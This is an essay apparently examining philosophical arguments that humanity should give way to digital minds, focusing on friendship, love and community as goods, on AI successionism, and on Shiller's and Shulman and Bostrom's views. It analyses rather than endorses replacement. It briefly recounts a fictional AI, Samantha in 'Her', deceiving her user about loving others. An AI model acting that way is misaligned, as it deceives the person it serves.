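# Friendship, Love and Community in Arguments for Replacing Humanity with Digital Minds

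## The replacement argument and the goods of relationship

According to the replacement argument, which some philosophers and technologists defend, humanity should make way for artificial minds if their lives would go better than human lives, or equally well on fewer resources. The argument belongs to the part of ethics that deals with how many future people there should be, how well they should live, and whether it matters who they are. It fails, or at least needs limits, if only humans can have friendship, love and community, or if existing friendships and communities have a claim on people that new ones could not cancel. But if digital minds could have all of these goods, and more of them than humans do, then they count in favour of replacement.

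A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind could be conscious. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that it could, and that its life could go well or badly for it, because a world of unconscious machines would contain no love.

Replacement could be gradual or forced. In gradual replacement, humans have fewer children or none, artificial beings take their place, and nobody kills anyone. In forced replacement, someone kills existing people, or takes away what they need to live, to make room for artificial beings. Almost everyone who defends replacement in print defends the gradual kind, and several objections that work well against forced replacement are much weaker against a slow, voluntary decline.

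### Who wants AI to succeed humanity

The idea has supporters outside philosophy. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Samuel calls the outlook AI successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should hand the world over to it, even if humans then die out. The symposium's organiser, an AI market researcher named Daniel Faggella, speaks of a "worthy successor". In a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would be glad to let it decide the future of life in humanity's place.

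Successionists often describe the machines as offspring. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, compared AIs to children in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, and said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a hostile account of why such ideas spread, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec calling future machines "mind children". The popular case for replacement therefore already appeals to a relationship, since parents do make way for their children. Whether people are parents to the machines they build is a separate question, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objects that most humans want their own children to inherit the future.

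Two similar views are easy to confuse with the view that digital minds should replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label obscures a larger group who reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to take over from biological humanity, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Some people inside AI companies hold the second view, expecting humans to survive under the rule of a benevolent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes one lab employee who is resigned to that outcome as better than everyone dying. Support for it is disputed. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive denied that he or his company favours such a handover. Humans who lost control of their future in this way could still have friends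 and families, so the handover debate is mostly about self-government.

### Shiller's argument

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Derek Shiller argued that once people can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives than humans have, and can support them more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller begins by assuming that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish. The relevant traits include consciousness, emotional capacity, creativity, free will in whatever sense humans have it, and the ability to take part in interpersonal relationships. On this assumption, artificial creatures with the right design would fall in love. Shiller does not try to prove the assumption, but he argues briefly in a footnote that if artificial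 parts can do what neurons do, then the right arrangement of them should act as humans act, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences. The assumption is a large one for friendship and love, because it treats the capacity for relationships as a trait that designers can supply, which rules out the objection that the successors would have no friends.

Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped human ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and the results include ageing, insatiable desires, cruelty, and bias against other groups. None of these is inevitable in an intelligent being. Artificial creatures could instead be rational, emotionally stable, deeply caring, loyal, respectful and good-humoured. Many of these traits make someone a good friend, so Shiller's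 successors would be capable of relationships and have better characters than humans bring to them.

The moral premise is what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should, even when their choice changes who those future beings will be. The last clause is a response to the nonidentity problem. A big social choice, such as whether to conserve resources, affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people come to exist. Suppose a generation burns through its resources and its descendants have poor lives that are still worth living. Those descendants cannot complain that the choice made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Yet most people think the choice was wrong.

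Shiller argues that anyone who condemns the wasteful generation accepts a companion principle, which forbids small gains for the living that do far greater harm to future generations, whoever those generations turn out to be. He thinks one cannot accept this ban on harming the future and still deny a duty to benefit it, for two reasons. First, when a choice determines who will exist, it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's well-being. "Do not lower future well-being" can then only mean "do not pick the option with the lower level", which is hard to distinguish from "pick the option with the higher level". Second, nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the far future, so a morality that counted the harms and gave no weight to the benefits would forbid almost everything.

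The practical reason shows that future benefits must have some weight, but not that they have as much weight as harms. The reason about identity is stronger, but it does not obviously refute the view that each generation owes its successors decent lives and that improvement beyond this is optional. On that view, ruinous climate change is wrong, but people are free to go on having human children whose lives are merely good. Shiller fairly describes the claim that we owe little to future generations as an extreme view with few adherents, but a duty to provide decent lives is not especially small.

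The conclusion follows quickly from the principle because human lives are far from the best possible, and artificial creatures could turn finite land, energy, effort and raw materials into more well-being. Shiller compares the choice with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. On Shiller's reading, parents should choose a silicon child if that is the best child available. He responds to the suggestion that humans might improve themselves instead by arguing that building a good life from scratch will probably be easier than repairing an organism that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space.

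The thesis is milder in practice than the word "extinction" suggests. Shiller says it does not justify forcing the change on living people against their wishes or call for anyone's suicide. Humanity could end by generational replacement or by dwindling, with each generation much smaller than the one before. He does not want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or only "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He adds that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

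Shiller rarely counts human relationships among the things that might be lost if humanity were replaced. He grants that people are attached to their own species, but he compares this attachment to partiality for one's own sex, subculture or race, and asks readers to set such biases aside. People don't usually call it bias when a woman rushes to her brother's hospital bed rather than a stranger's. If attachment to humanity, or to some community within it, resembles her love for her brother, then setting it aside removes a relevant reason from the discussion. Shiller is right to discount the attachment if it is more like racial preference.

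Shiller closes by saying that readers may take the argument as a reductio, that is, as evidence that at least one of its assumptions is false. He sees three ways a sceptic could reject it: artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never know whether we have made one; we may owe future generations little; or humans may have some value that is hard to replace. He answers the suggestions that imperfection or diversity is that value, and he dismisses naturalness as an ad hoc choice. But he allows that he may have overlooked something, and friendship, love and community are obvious candidates.

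### What makes a life go well

The claim that one being has a better life than another depends on some account of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. Following Derek Parfit, philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and friendship has a different place in each.

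Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham held that a pleasure's value depends on its duration and intensity. On this view, friends matter because they are enjoyable, and anything equally enjoyable would be just as good. A solitary digital mind in uninterrupted bliss would therefore have a better life than a woman with lifelong friends and ordinary troubles. Critics of hedonism have a similar, older example, in which a barely sentient oyster feels a faint pleasure for so long that its life counts as better than any human life. They also use Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives users any experiences they like, and so could make them feel they have close friends when nobody else is there. Many people would refuse to plug in. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is a useful habit of thought but poor evidence about value, and the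 *Well-Being* entry warns against treating the thought experiment as a quick refutation of hedonism.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. They can explain what is wrong with the machine, because someone who wants a friend wants an actual friend, and the machine does not supply one. But on their view, friendship matters only to those who desire it. Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving each morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. On the simplest version of the theory, where more satisfied desire means a better life, taking up the drug makes a person's life better. A designer of digital minds could exploit the same flaw by building minds with intense desires that are very easy to satisfy and no wish for company. More refined versions give priority to desires about the shape of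 one's whole life, or count only the desires that a fully informed person would have. These versions can handle the drug case, but it is less clear that they can handle a mind built from the start so that even its fully informed desires about its whole life are easy to satisfy.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things make a life better even apart from pleasure or desire. Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) gives knowledge, love and friendship as typical entries. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher also suggests testing an entry, such as friendship, by comparing two people whose lives contain the same goods in the same amounts, except that one has a friendship the other lacks. If their lives seem to go equally well,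 friendship should probably come off the list. Most people will think the two lives do not go equally well, although Fletcher warns that such judgements can mislead, for instance when people are really thinking of the useful things friends do.

Opponents of replacement might turn to a list of this kind because it explains what the blissful hermit and the mind with easily satisfied cravings lack that ordinary humans have. Fletcher leaves open whether some of his goods are necessary for a good life, however much of the others it contains. If friendship is necessary in that way, no amount of solitary pleasure could give a digital mind a good life, and a plan to fill the world with solitary digital minds would not create the good lives meant to justify it.

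This resistance is limited, however. A list that includes friendship does not specify who the friends must be. Fletcher observes that friendship consists partly of positive attitudes, such as affection, and Shiller assumes that designers can build the capacity for those. So the list rules out solitary successors, but not those that form friendships. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds might even surpass humans in friendship. An opponent could answer that the human list is not the right one for digital minds. Some philosophers think that well-being differs between kinds of being, and Hooker (2022), in *Deep personal relationships, value, merit, and change*, confines his questions to human well-being because he finds them difficult enough already. But if friendship were not part of a digital mind's good, such a mind could flourish without it, and the hermit would again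 be a candidate to replace humanity.

### Three claims about the value of friendship

So far this report has treated friendship only as part of individual lives. It is also a relational good, meaning that, unlike pleasure, it exists only when two or more subjects stand in a certain relation. A person can love someone who does not know she exists, but a loving relationship requires both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* defines friendship as a personal relationship in which each friend cares about the other's welfare for the other's own sake, with some degree of intimacy. Other relational goods are less intimate. The encyclopedia's *Personal Relationship Goods* includes the trust and solidarity that can exist between fellow citizens who have never met, and the continuity with past and future that comes from belonging to a family.

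"Friendship is valuable" can mean at least three things. It can mean that being in a friendship is good for each friend, that an existing friendship is itself worth preserving, or that friends have special reasons to look after one another which they do not have towards strangers.

Suppose two neighbours, Nora and Tomas, have eaten together every Sunday for thirty years. A planner who controls the town's electricity can keep heating their houses, or she can cut them off, knowing that they will not survive the winter, and use the power to run two digital minds who would be closer friends than Nora and Tomas and remain so for much longer. The second option would be forced replacement on a very small scale.

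If the planner cares about friendship only because it is good for those who have it, she has a reason to cut the power. Nora and Tomas each lose something, but the digital pair gain more of the same thing. The more she values friendship, the stronger this reason becomes, so convincing her that she has underestimated friendship would only give her more reason to do it. She might still refuse because killing is wrong, but that objection doesn't depend on friendship and would equally protect two neighbours who had never spoken.

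Suppose instead she thinks that this particular friendship is worth preserving. The digital friendship would also be good, but creating it does not preserve the existing one, any more than commissioning a better painting preserves an old one. She therefore has a reason to keep the heating on that more friendship elsewhere does not automatically satisfy, though other reasons may still outweigh it.

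The special reasons friends have to care for each other are harder for the planner to count, because they are not her reasons. If Tomas learned of the plan, he would have a reason to protect Nora because she is his friend. This is different from a reason to produce as much friendship as possible, and it would be strange for him to stand aside because two other beings would then be better friends than he and Nora are. In *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, Kapur (1991) distinguishes friendships that people value chiefly for their usefulness from "end friendships", which they value chiefly for their own sake. She argues that end friendships are a challenge to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Tomas does not share the planner's consequentialist reasoning. Whether she should give his reasons any weight is a further question, since she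 is not Nora's friend.

Some opponents of succession reason much as Tomas does, but on a larger scale. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for a future in which humanity's actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they spread more slowly and achieve less total value than an AI successor would.

In a version of the case closer to what Shiller proposes, the planner leaves the heating on. Nora and Tomas grow old, eat their Sunday dinners, and die when they would have died anyway, and the next pair of friends to live in the town is digital. Nobody has destroyed their friendship, and Tomas never had to defend Nora from anyone. The two claims that protected them against the planner seem to give much less reason to object here. Those claims could still have some force for a relation that normally outlasts its members, such as a family line or the town itself. The claim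 that friendship is good for friends favours the digital pair in both versions, provided that they really would be the better friends, which so far is only stipulated.

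## Whether digital minds could have more friendship than humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives reasons to think that actual digital minds might be better friends than Nora and Tomas. It discusses super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined creature that gains so much more than others lose that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it.

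Shulman and Bostrom look for super-beneficiaries under each theory of well-being. Under hedonism and desire theories, their candidates resemble the blissful hermit and the mind with easily satisfied cravings, neither of which needs company. They discuss friendship only under objective list theories, in two sentences. They suggest that friendship might consist of basic constituents, such as loyalty, understanding of each other's personalities and interests, and a history of interaction. Designers could then recombine these in the most efficient form, and digital minds could perhaps sustain more and deeper friendships than humans can, for far longer.

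"More friendship" could mean that each digital mind has more friends, or better ones, than a human has. It could also mean that each has about as many as a human, but the same resources support many more minds. The paper's two sentences about friendship concern the individual mind, but much of the paper concerns the number of minds and their cost. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper conflates such claims. The paper lists fast reproduction as a path to super-beneficiaries, although a huge population can produce a lot of well-being without any of its members being efficient.

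### Cheaper lives

A digital mind needs no food and does not age or catch diseases, and virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and cars. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect digital minds to be much cheaper to keep than humans at the same standard of living. As an illustration, they suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

Ten digital minds over twelve months make 120 mind-months, against one for the human. Suppose everyone, human or digital, has five close friends, and each friendship is split equally between the two friends. The ten digital minds then account for 25 friendships, or 300 friendship-months over the year, while the human accounts for 2.5 friendship-months in one month. The ratio is again 120, and it would be the same for any number of friends, as long as humans and digital minds had equally many. If each digital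 mind had only one close friend where a human has five, the energy would still support 24 times as much friendship.

The weak point is the figure, which is hypothetical. The forum commentary notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital subsistence will be cheaper, apart from an expectation that hardware costs will fall. The illustration also includes only the cost of energy, not hardware, and doesn't account for how much free time the minds would have. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulated human brains, or "ems", Hanson (2016) expects competition to push wages close to the cost of running the hardware. His ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, so they would have friends but little leisure to spend with them.

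### Running faster

Computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than a human. Two friends running at a thousand times human speed could fit a thousand years of Sunday dinners into one calendar year. That might seem to justify multiplying the 120 by another 1,000.

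That would be a mistake, because faster minds need more hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. A thousand years of friendship experienced in one year then costs about as much as a thousand years at the ordinary pace. The only saving is on memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but around the same amount of memory to hold the contents of its brain.

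Let *m* be the yearly cost of a mind's memory and *c* the yearly cost of its computing at human speed. At *s* times human speed, a calendar year costs *m* + *cs* and contains *s* subjective years, so each subjective year costs *c* + *m*/*s*. If memory costs 10 and computing costs 90, a subjective year costs 100 at human speed, 95 at double speed and 90.01 at a thousand times human speed, but never less than 90. Shulman and Bostrom add that further speedups become more expensive near the limits of the technology, so the price of a year of friendship would eventually rise again.

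Two friends with one calendar year left before their hardware fails would also have good reason to pay for speed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that speeding up can benefit a mind that already exists, which appeals to people who want to benefit existing beings and see no point in creating new ones. But speed makes it harder to spend time with others. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because over longer distances the signal delay exceeds their reaction time. If Nora befriended a mind running at that speed, the week between their dinners would last about 19 years for her friend.

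All this assumes, as Shulman and Bostrom do, that subjective time is the right measure. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues that it may not be. He examines two plausible accounts of what it is for time to feel longer, and finds that neither makes a pain worse merely because it feels longer. He expects the same to hold for pleasures, so his argument applies to the enjoyment friends take in each other. It applies less clearly to the rest of friendship, since the fast pair really do have a thousand dinners, and probably make up after many quarrels, however long it all feels. Still, anyone who measures friendship by clock time should conclude that the fast pair have used a thousand times the resources for the same amount of friendship.

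### Longer lives, better memories, fewer vices

Nora and Tomas had thirty years of Sunday dinners. Minds that do not age could continue a friendship like theirs for three hundred years. A longer friendship also takes less effort per year in one respect, because the friends only have to get to know each other once.

Digital minds might not live that long. Shulman and Bostrom observe in the same paper that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with the newest edition, and that economic pressure could make such deletions very frequent. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task. Even if the technology allowed friendships to last three hundred years, most minds in such a society might exist for only an afternoon.

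Better memory would help digital minds keep friends. Dunbar (2025) reports in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* that emotional closeness between human friends declines measurably within a few months when they do not meet often enough. A digital mind could perhaps resume a friendship exactly where it left off, even after ten years of silence.

Better character should also help digital minds keep their friends. Shiller's designers leave out cruelty and put in loyalty, and Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that begin life perfectly motivated to do what is right. Fewer friendships would then end in betrayal. But loyalty may conflict with perfect moral motivation. If doing right means always producing the best results overall, a perfectly moral mind would leave its friend's bedside whenever a stranger needed it slightly more. Kapur described this conflict between friendship and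 consequentialism, and designers would have to settle it.

### Assembling a friendship from its parts

A family solicitor can be loyal to a client, understand her thoroughly and have worked for her for thirty years without being her friend. Shulman and Bostrom's three constituents are therefore not enough for friendship, but they offer them only as examples and could easily add affection and shared activity, which philosophers' accounts of friendship regularly include. It is harder to say whether designers could make the constituents separately and then combine them.

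The parts of a human friendship tend to produce one another. Tomas understands Nora because of all those Sundays, and he is loyal to her partly because of that understanding. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think some such connection is essential. Cocking and Kennett hold that close friends change each other. A man might take up opera because his friend loves it, or learn from her that he is tenacious, so the person she knows is partly a result of the friendship. Brink argues that an account of friendship must give weight to the history between two friends in its own right if it is to justify their concern for each other as friends. On Sherman's reading of Aristotle, friends must arrive at their shared values by deliberating together, rather than just happen to have the same ones.

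History is the only constituent on the list that nobody can make in advance. If a factory made two minds, each with a built-in loyalty to the other and a complete file on the other's personality, they would have loyalty and understanding on their first day but no past. Their values would be identical but not shared in Sherman's sense. An engineer could give them memories of thirty years of dinners, but the dinners would not have happened. Whether built-in affection is genuine is a separate question.

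This is an objection to instant friendship and to the idea that designers could recombine the parts of friendship however they like. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that digital friendships could be deep. Two minds designed with the patience and good humour that help friendships form could meet as strangers and become friends in the ordinary way. The parts also don't have to develop in a fixed order. Parents are devoted to a newborn they don't yet know, and spouses in an arranged marriage may be loyal to each other well before they understand each other. So if the parts of friendship must grow out of one another, digital minds can still become friends, but it takes them time.

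### How many close friends one mind can have

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people should have only as many friends as they can live together with. He thinks that friends spend their lives in each other's company, and nobody can divide himself among many people. One's friends must also be friends with each other, since they will all spend their days together. And it is hard to share joy and grief closely with many people, because one friend may be celebrating while another mourns. In an earlier chapter, he also says that one has to become familiar with a friend through experience, which is very hard.

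The University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018) reports on work by Jeffrey Hall, who surveyed 355 adults who had recently moved home and followed 112 first-year students through their first weeks on campus. He estimated that it takes 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends, and more than 200 to become good friends. Hours spent working together counted for less, so the long hours that Hanson's ems would work together might do less to make them friends. Hall's estimates rely on people's own reports, and they do not show that 200 hours together would make any two people friends.

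Friendships also take time to keep up. Dunbar describes personal networks as nested layers of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people. A friend needs contact at least once a week to stay among someone's closest five, once a month to stay among the 15, and once a year to stay among the 150. *Beyond Dunbar circles* (2021) reports that people give about 40% of their social time to the innermost circle, 20% to the next and 40% to everyone else. With Dunbar's layer sizes, that is 8% for each of the closest five, 2% for each of the next ten and about 0.3% for each of the remaining 135. *Social Physics* (2026) notes that researchers still argue about the exact sizes, but it treats the scarcity of time and attention behind them as well established.

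*Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists the constraints on human friendship as time for interaction, memory, social motivation and cognitive ability. Designers who could build a digital mind could presumably enlarge its memory, motivation and ability. They might also be able to stop its affection from fading, so that it could keep old friends with very little effort and go on making new ones for centuries.

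Limited time is a harder constraint to remove. A mind that attends to one friend at a time and has *H* free hours can give each of *n* friends *H*/*n* hours. Running minds faster does not help, because a friendship between two fast minds takes as many subjective hours as one between two slow ones. A much larger mind might manage many conversations at once, and a copied mind could be in two places, although copying brings other difficulties. So there may be no maximum number of friends that applies to every possible mind. But if shared activity is part of friendship itself, a designer who enabled friends to spend fewer hours together would also be giving them less friendship.

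Aristotle's point about mutual friends is partly that friendships multiply faster than the people in a circle. Six people who are all friends with one another have 15 friendships to maintain, and 51 people have 1,275. Even-tempered minds could cope with a larger circle than humans can, and friends who don't mind meeting separately can avoid the problem.

The difficulty he raises about joy and grief also grows with the number of friends. Suppose each friend is in mourning one week in fifty, independently of the others. Someone with five friends would then have at least one in mourning about one week in ten, and someone with 150 would have at least one in mourning about nineteen weeks in twenty. This seems to be mostly a human difficulty. A digital mind might be able to grieve and celebrate at the same time, and it would have less to grieve over if its friends' lives went as well as their designers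 hoped.

Plutarch, in *De amicorum multitudine*, an essay on having many friends that Frank Cole Babbitt translated in 1928, compares affection divided among many friends to a river that weakens when it splits into many channels. That may be true only of humans, but his other observations are harder to set aside. Friends call for help at the same time, he writes, one wanting company on a voyage while another has a case in court and a third is getting married. People accept "I forgot" from a friend who let them down, but it makes them jealous to hear that he was busy with another friend. Loyalty involves putting a friend first, and no mind, however it is designed, can put two friends first when it can help only one. A mind with ten thousand friends could favour all of them over strangers, but it would often have to disappoint some for the sake of others.

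Plutarch also thinks that anyone close to many different people would need to be like Proteus, the sea god who changed shape at will, and would have no settled character. He assumes that friends must be alike, which Cocking and Kennett deny. But their own view, that close friends shape each other, suggests a similar problem. Either each of ten thousand friends can shape a mind only slightly, or the mind gets pulled in ten thousand directions. More memory doesn't obviously help, because all of those friends are shaping the same self. This limit seems to come from friendship, at least the closest kind, and not from human weakness. Nobody knows where it would fall for a mind much larger than a human's.

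### Whether another friend adds as much as the last

Many of the studies Dunbar reviews find that people with about five close friends do best in health and well-being. In one study of 38,300 Europeans over 50, people with either fewer or more friends than that had a higher risk of developing symptoms of depression. Dunbar thinks people with too many friends do worse because they have less time for each. A mind with plenty of time would not have that problem.

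Malone, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *A direct test of the belongingness hypothesis*, come closer to separating dilution from the value of another friend. They asked three groups of college students, 1,737 in all, to list everyone very close to them. They counted a relationship as "whole" only if it met seven conditions, including weekly contact, a stable shared history, an expected future and mutual concern. Students with more whole relationships felt a stronger sense of belonging, but in two of the three studies the gains shrank as the number rose, even though every relationship counted met all seven conditions.

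Designers might remove this effect as well. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance limit human pleasures, and that digital minds could do without them. The forum commentary replies that if the best lives balance several goods, a mind that never tired of one good might never move on to the others. A mind designed to have as much friendship as possible could end up with little knowledge or achievement. Besides, Malone and colleagues measured how people feel, and an objective list theorist can hold that a hundredth friend improves a life without adding to anyone's sense of belonging, though she would probably say that it improves the life less than the first friend did.

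If so, giving one mind more friends is a poor way to produce value. If, for illustration, the value of friends to a mind grew with the square root of their number, a mind with 500 close friends would get ten times as much value from them as a mind with five, despite having a hundred times as many. This doesn't affect the 120-to-1 ratio that results from digital minds needing fewer resources to live, because that ratio comes from adding minds with an ordinary number of friends. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists the lack of a clear upper limit on a digital mind's welfare as one reason to expect super-beneficiaries. That may be right about pleasure, but friendship is a much less promising source of unlimited welfare.

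### What abundance would support

If digital minds are conscious, their friendships are real, and they use as little energy as in the illustration, the same energy would support far more friendship among them than among humans. Opponents of replacement could not then object that the successors would have too few friends. Most of the gain would come from there being more minds. Each mind could plausibly also have longer and more faithful friendships than humans do, but the case for each having enormous numbers of close friends is weak. Friendship therefore supports the claim that digital minds could live equally good lives on fewer resources more strongly than the claim that each would live a vastly better life. How much the extra friendships are worth depends on how the value of friendship adds up across a population.

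Even then, the greater amount of friendship matters only when we consider friendship as something good for the friends. It gives Tomas no reason to stop protecting Nora, and it does not preserve the friendship they already have.

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend replacing humanity. They compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving the rest to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the second policy is about 99.99% as good as the first. Shulman and Bostrom think the second policy might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. A strict maximiser would still give the last 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries. For anyone less strict, abundant digital friendship is a strong reason to create digital friends but only a very weak reason to get rid of humans.

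## Whether relationships among designed beings are genuine

This report has so far assumed that digital minds would have friendships. A sceptic can accept that such minds are conscious and would regularly spend time together for centuries, and still deny that any of them would be friends. She might think that a thing people built has no welfare of its own for a friend to care about, so nobody can be its friend. Or she might think that affection installed by an engineer does not belong to the mind that has it. Both doubts depend on what friendship requires.

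### The usual conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of friendship includes mutual care and intimacy. In *With Friends Like These* (2025), Lott and Hasselberger add two conditions in the spirit of Aristotle: friends recognise and welcome each other's care, and they share some part of their lives. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in an interview with Sventek, *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (2026), sets similar conditions for an ideal friendship and also expects the friends to enjoy it. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher lists further conditions that Aristotelians often add: honesty, equality, and meeting in varied circumstances. Two people who only ever play tennis together would not meet the last of these. Lott and Hasselberger also expect friends to affirm the relationship voluntarily, so friends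 need some freedom to enter and leave it.

Shared activity is the easiest condition of friendship for two digital minds to satisfy. Tiberius titled a blog post "You can't bowl with a chatbot", but two digital minds could bowl with each other in a virtual alley, and it is hard to see why their friendship would need a physical one.

Intimacy seems harder without a body. Kind's *Love in the Time of AI* discusses the film *Her*, in which a man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system. The philosopher Troy Jollimore objects that Theodore can relate to Samantha only by imagining a body she does not have, and that her consciousness is presumably so unlike his that they could never understand each other. Kind answers that a clear-headed lover needn't imagine anything false, and that Samantha's behaviour suggests a mind not radically unlike a human one. Even if Jollimore is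 right, two minds like Samantha's would not face the same gap in understanding. Kind is more troubled by Samantha's dishonesty, because she let Theodore believe he was the only person she loved when she was in love with 641 people. But nothing about being an operating system forced her to deceive him.

Care is the hardest condition, because consciousness does not guarantee it. A good actor, for example, is conscious while only pretending to be in love. Kind also mentions Data, the *Star Trek* android, who is plausibly sentient but has no emotions until he gets a special chip. So a digital mind could be conscious and behave like a devoted friend without feeling any devotion.

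In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) argues that robots could plausibly be "virtue friends", the highest of Aristotle's three kinds of friend, above those valued for usefulness or pleasure. He gives two arguments for this in the IEET post from which the paper grew. The first is that future robots might acquire inner lives. The second is that inner lives might not matter, because nobody has direct access to a human friend's mind either. People can judge a friend only by behaviour, he argues, so a robot that behaved as well as a human friend should count equally as a friend.

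In *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, Klingsheim (2025) replies that Danaher confuses the evidence for friendship with friendship itself. In her example, Ala says he cares about Pia and acts accordingly, but only because her high social status secures his own. Pia therefore has all the usual evidence of friendship, even though Ala is at best a poor friend. Klingsheim adds that the evidence is also weaker for AI, because humans without friendly feelings usually reveal this eventually, whereas current AI systems act friendly without having such feelings.

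Klingsheim seems right about this, but a defender of replacement doesn't need the claim about behaviour. If digital minds can have inner lives, they can presumably care about each other, and Danaher's other route is enough. However, a planner who wanted to fill the world with friendship would still need to know whether she had succeeded, and she could learn little from the friendly behaviour of minds trained to behave that way.

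Some defenders of AI friendship argue that friendship doesn't require feelings. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) imagine two people, Shelly and Sam, who wish their friend Charlie equally well. Shelly is very emotional and Sam is not, so Shelly feels far more joy when Charlie succeeds, but this doesn't make her a better friend. They conclude that feelings are only a sign of what matters, which is that both parties have positive intentions towards each other and that most of their interactions are rewarding. In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) think that, by this standard, friendships between humans and AI probably already exist.

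Munn and Weijers are right that the strength of a feeling is a poor measure of friendship. But Sam still feels something, and how Charlie's life goes matters to him. Munn and Weijers think programmers can supply both good intentions and a way of registering rewards, so their definition appears to count two unconscious programs as friends if they pursue each other's goals and exchange praise. That may be an acceptable use of the word "friend", but it doesn't help the replacement argument, because such a friendship would not be good for anyone.

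### A good of one's own

Most sceptics say that an AI cannot care about its user. Lott and Hasselberger agree, but they argue mainly that the user cannot care about the AI as a friend would.

They compare a car with a camel. Both have parts with functions, so things can be good or bad for both. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But what counts as good condition in a car depends on what people want cars for. A camel's heart serves the camel's own life, so a vet can understand what it does without knowing that people ride camels. The camel therefore has a good of its own, unlike the car.

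Lott and Hasselberger argue that caring about something for its own sake involves a belief as well as a feeling. If a man said he was terrified of a water bottle but insisted that it wasn't dangerous, we would doubt that he was afraid. Similarly, nobody can care about a thing for its own sake without believing it has a good that matters independently of anyone else's purposes. A collector may keep a car in perfect condition because he admires its lines or its place in history, but if he says he does it for the car's sake, people will wonder whether he thinks the car is alive. Lott and Hasselberger class chatbots with cars as tools that people build for human ends, and conclude that nobody who understands what a chatbot is can be its friend.

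Users might answer that they love the character and not the software. Lott and Hasselberger reply that the character is also a tool. They imagine Lamentbot, a program that portrays a person in terrible distress so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. A virus that made the character happy would break Lamentbot rather than benefit it.

Suppose that Lamentbot is conscious and its distress is real. It works as its makers intended, but its life is dreadful, so what is good for it differs from what it was made to do. An engineer who wanted to relieve its misery, which might require breaking it, would be caring about it for its own sake in exactly the sense that Lott and Hasselberger describe.

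The argument therefore does not apply to a digital mind whose life can go well or badly for it. Lott and Hasselberger restrict their claims to the AI systems that existed when they wrote. A sceptic who wanted to extend the argument would need another premise, perhaps that nothing made for a purpose has a good beyond that purpose. But Lott and Hasselberger point out that people breed gentle dogs for companionship and use IVF to have children whom they hope to love, and that neither the dogs nor the children are mere tools. They explain this by saying that dogs and children are living beings, which suggests a different premise, that only living organisms have a good of their own.

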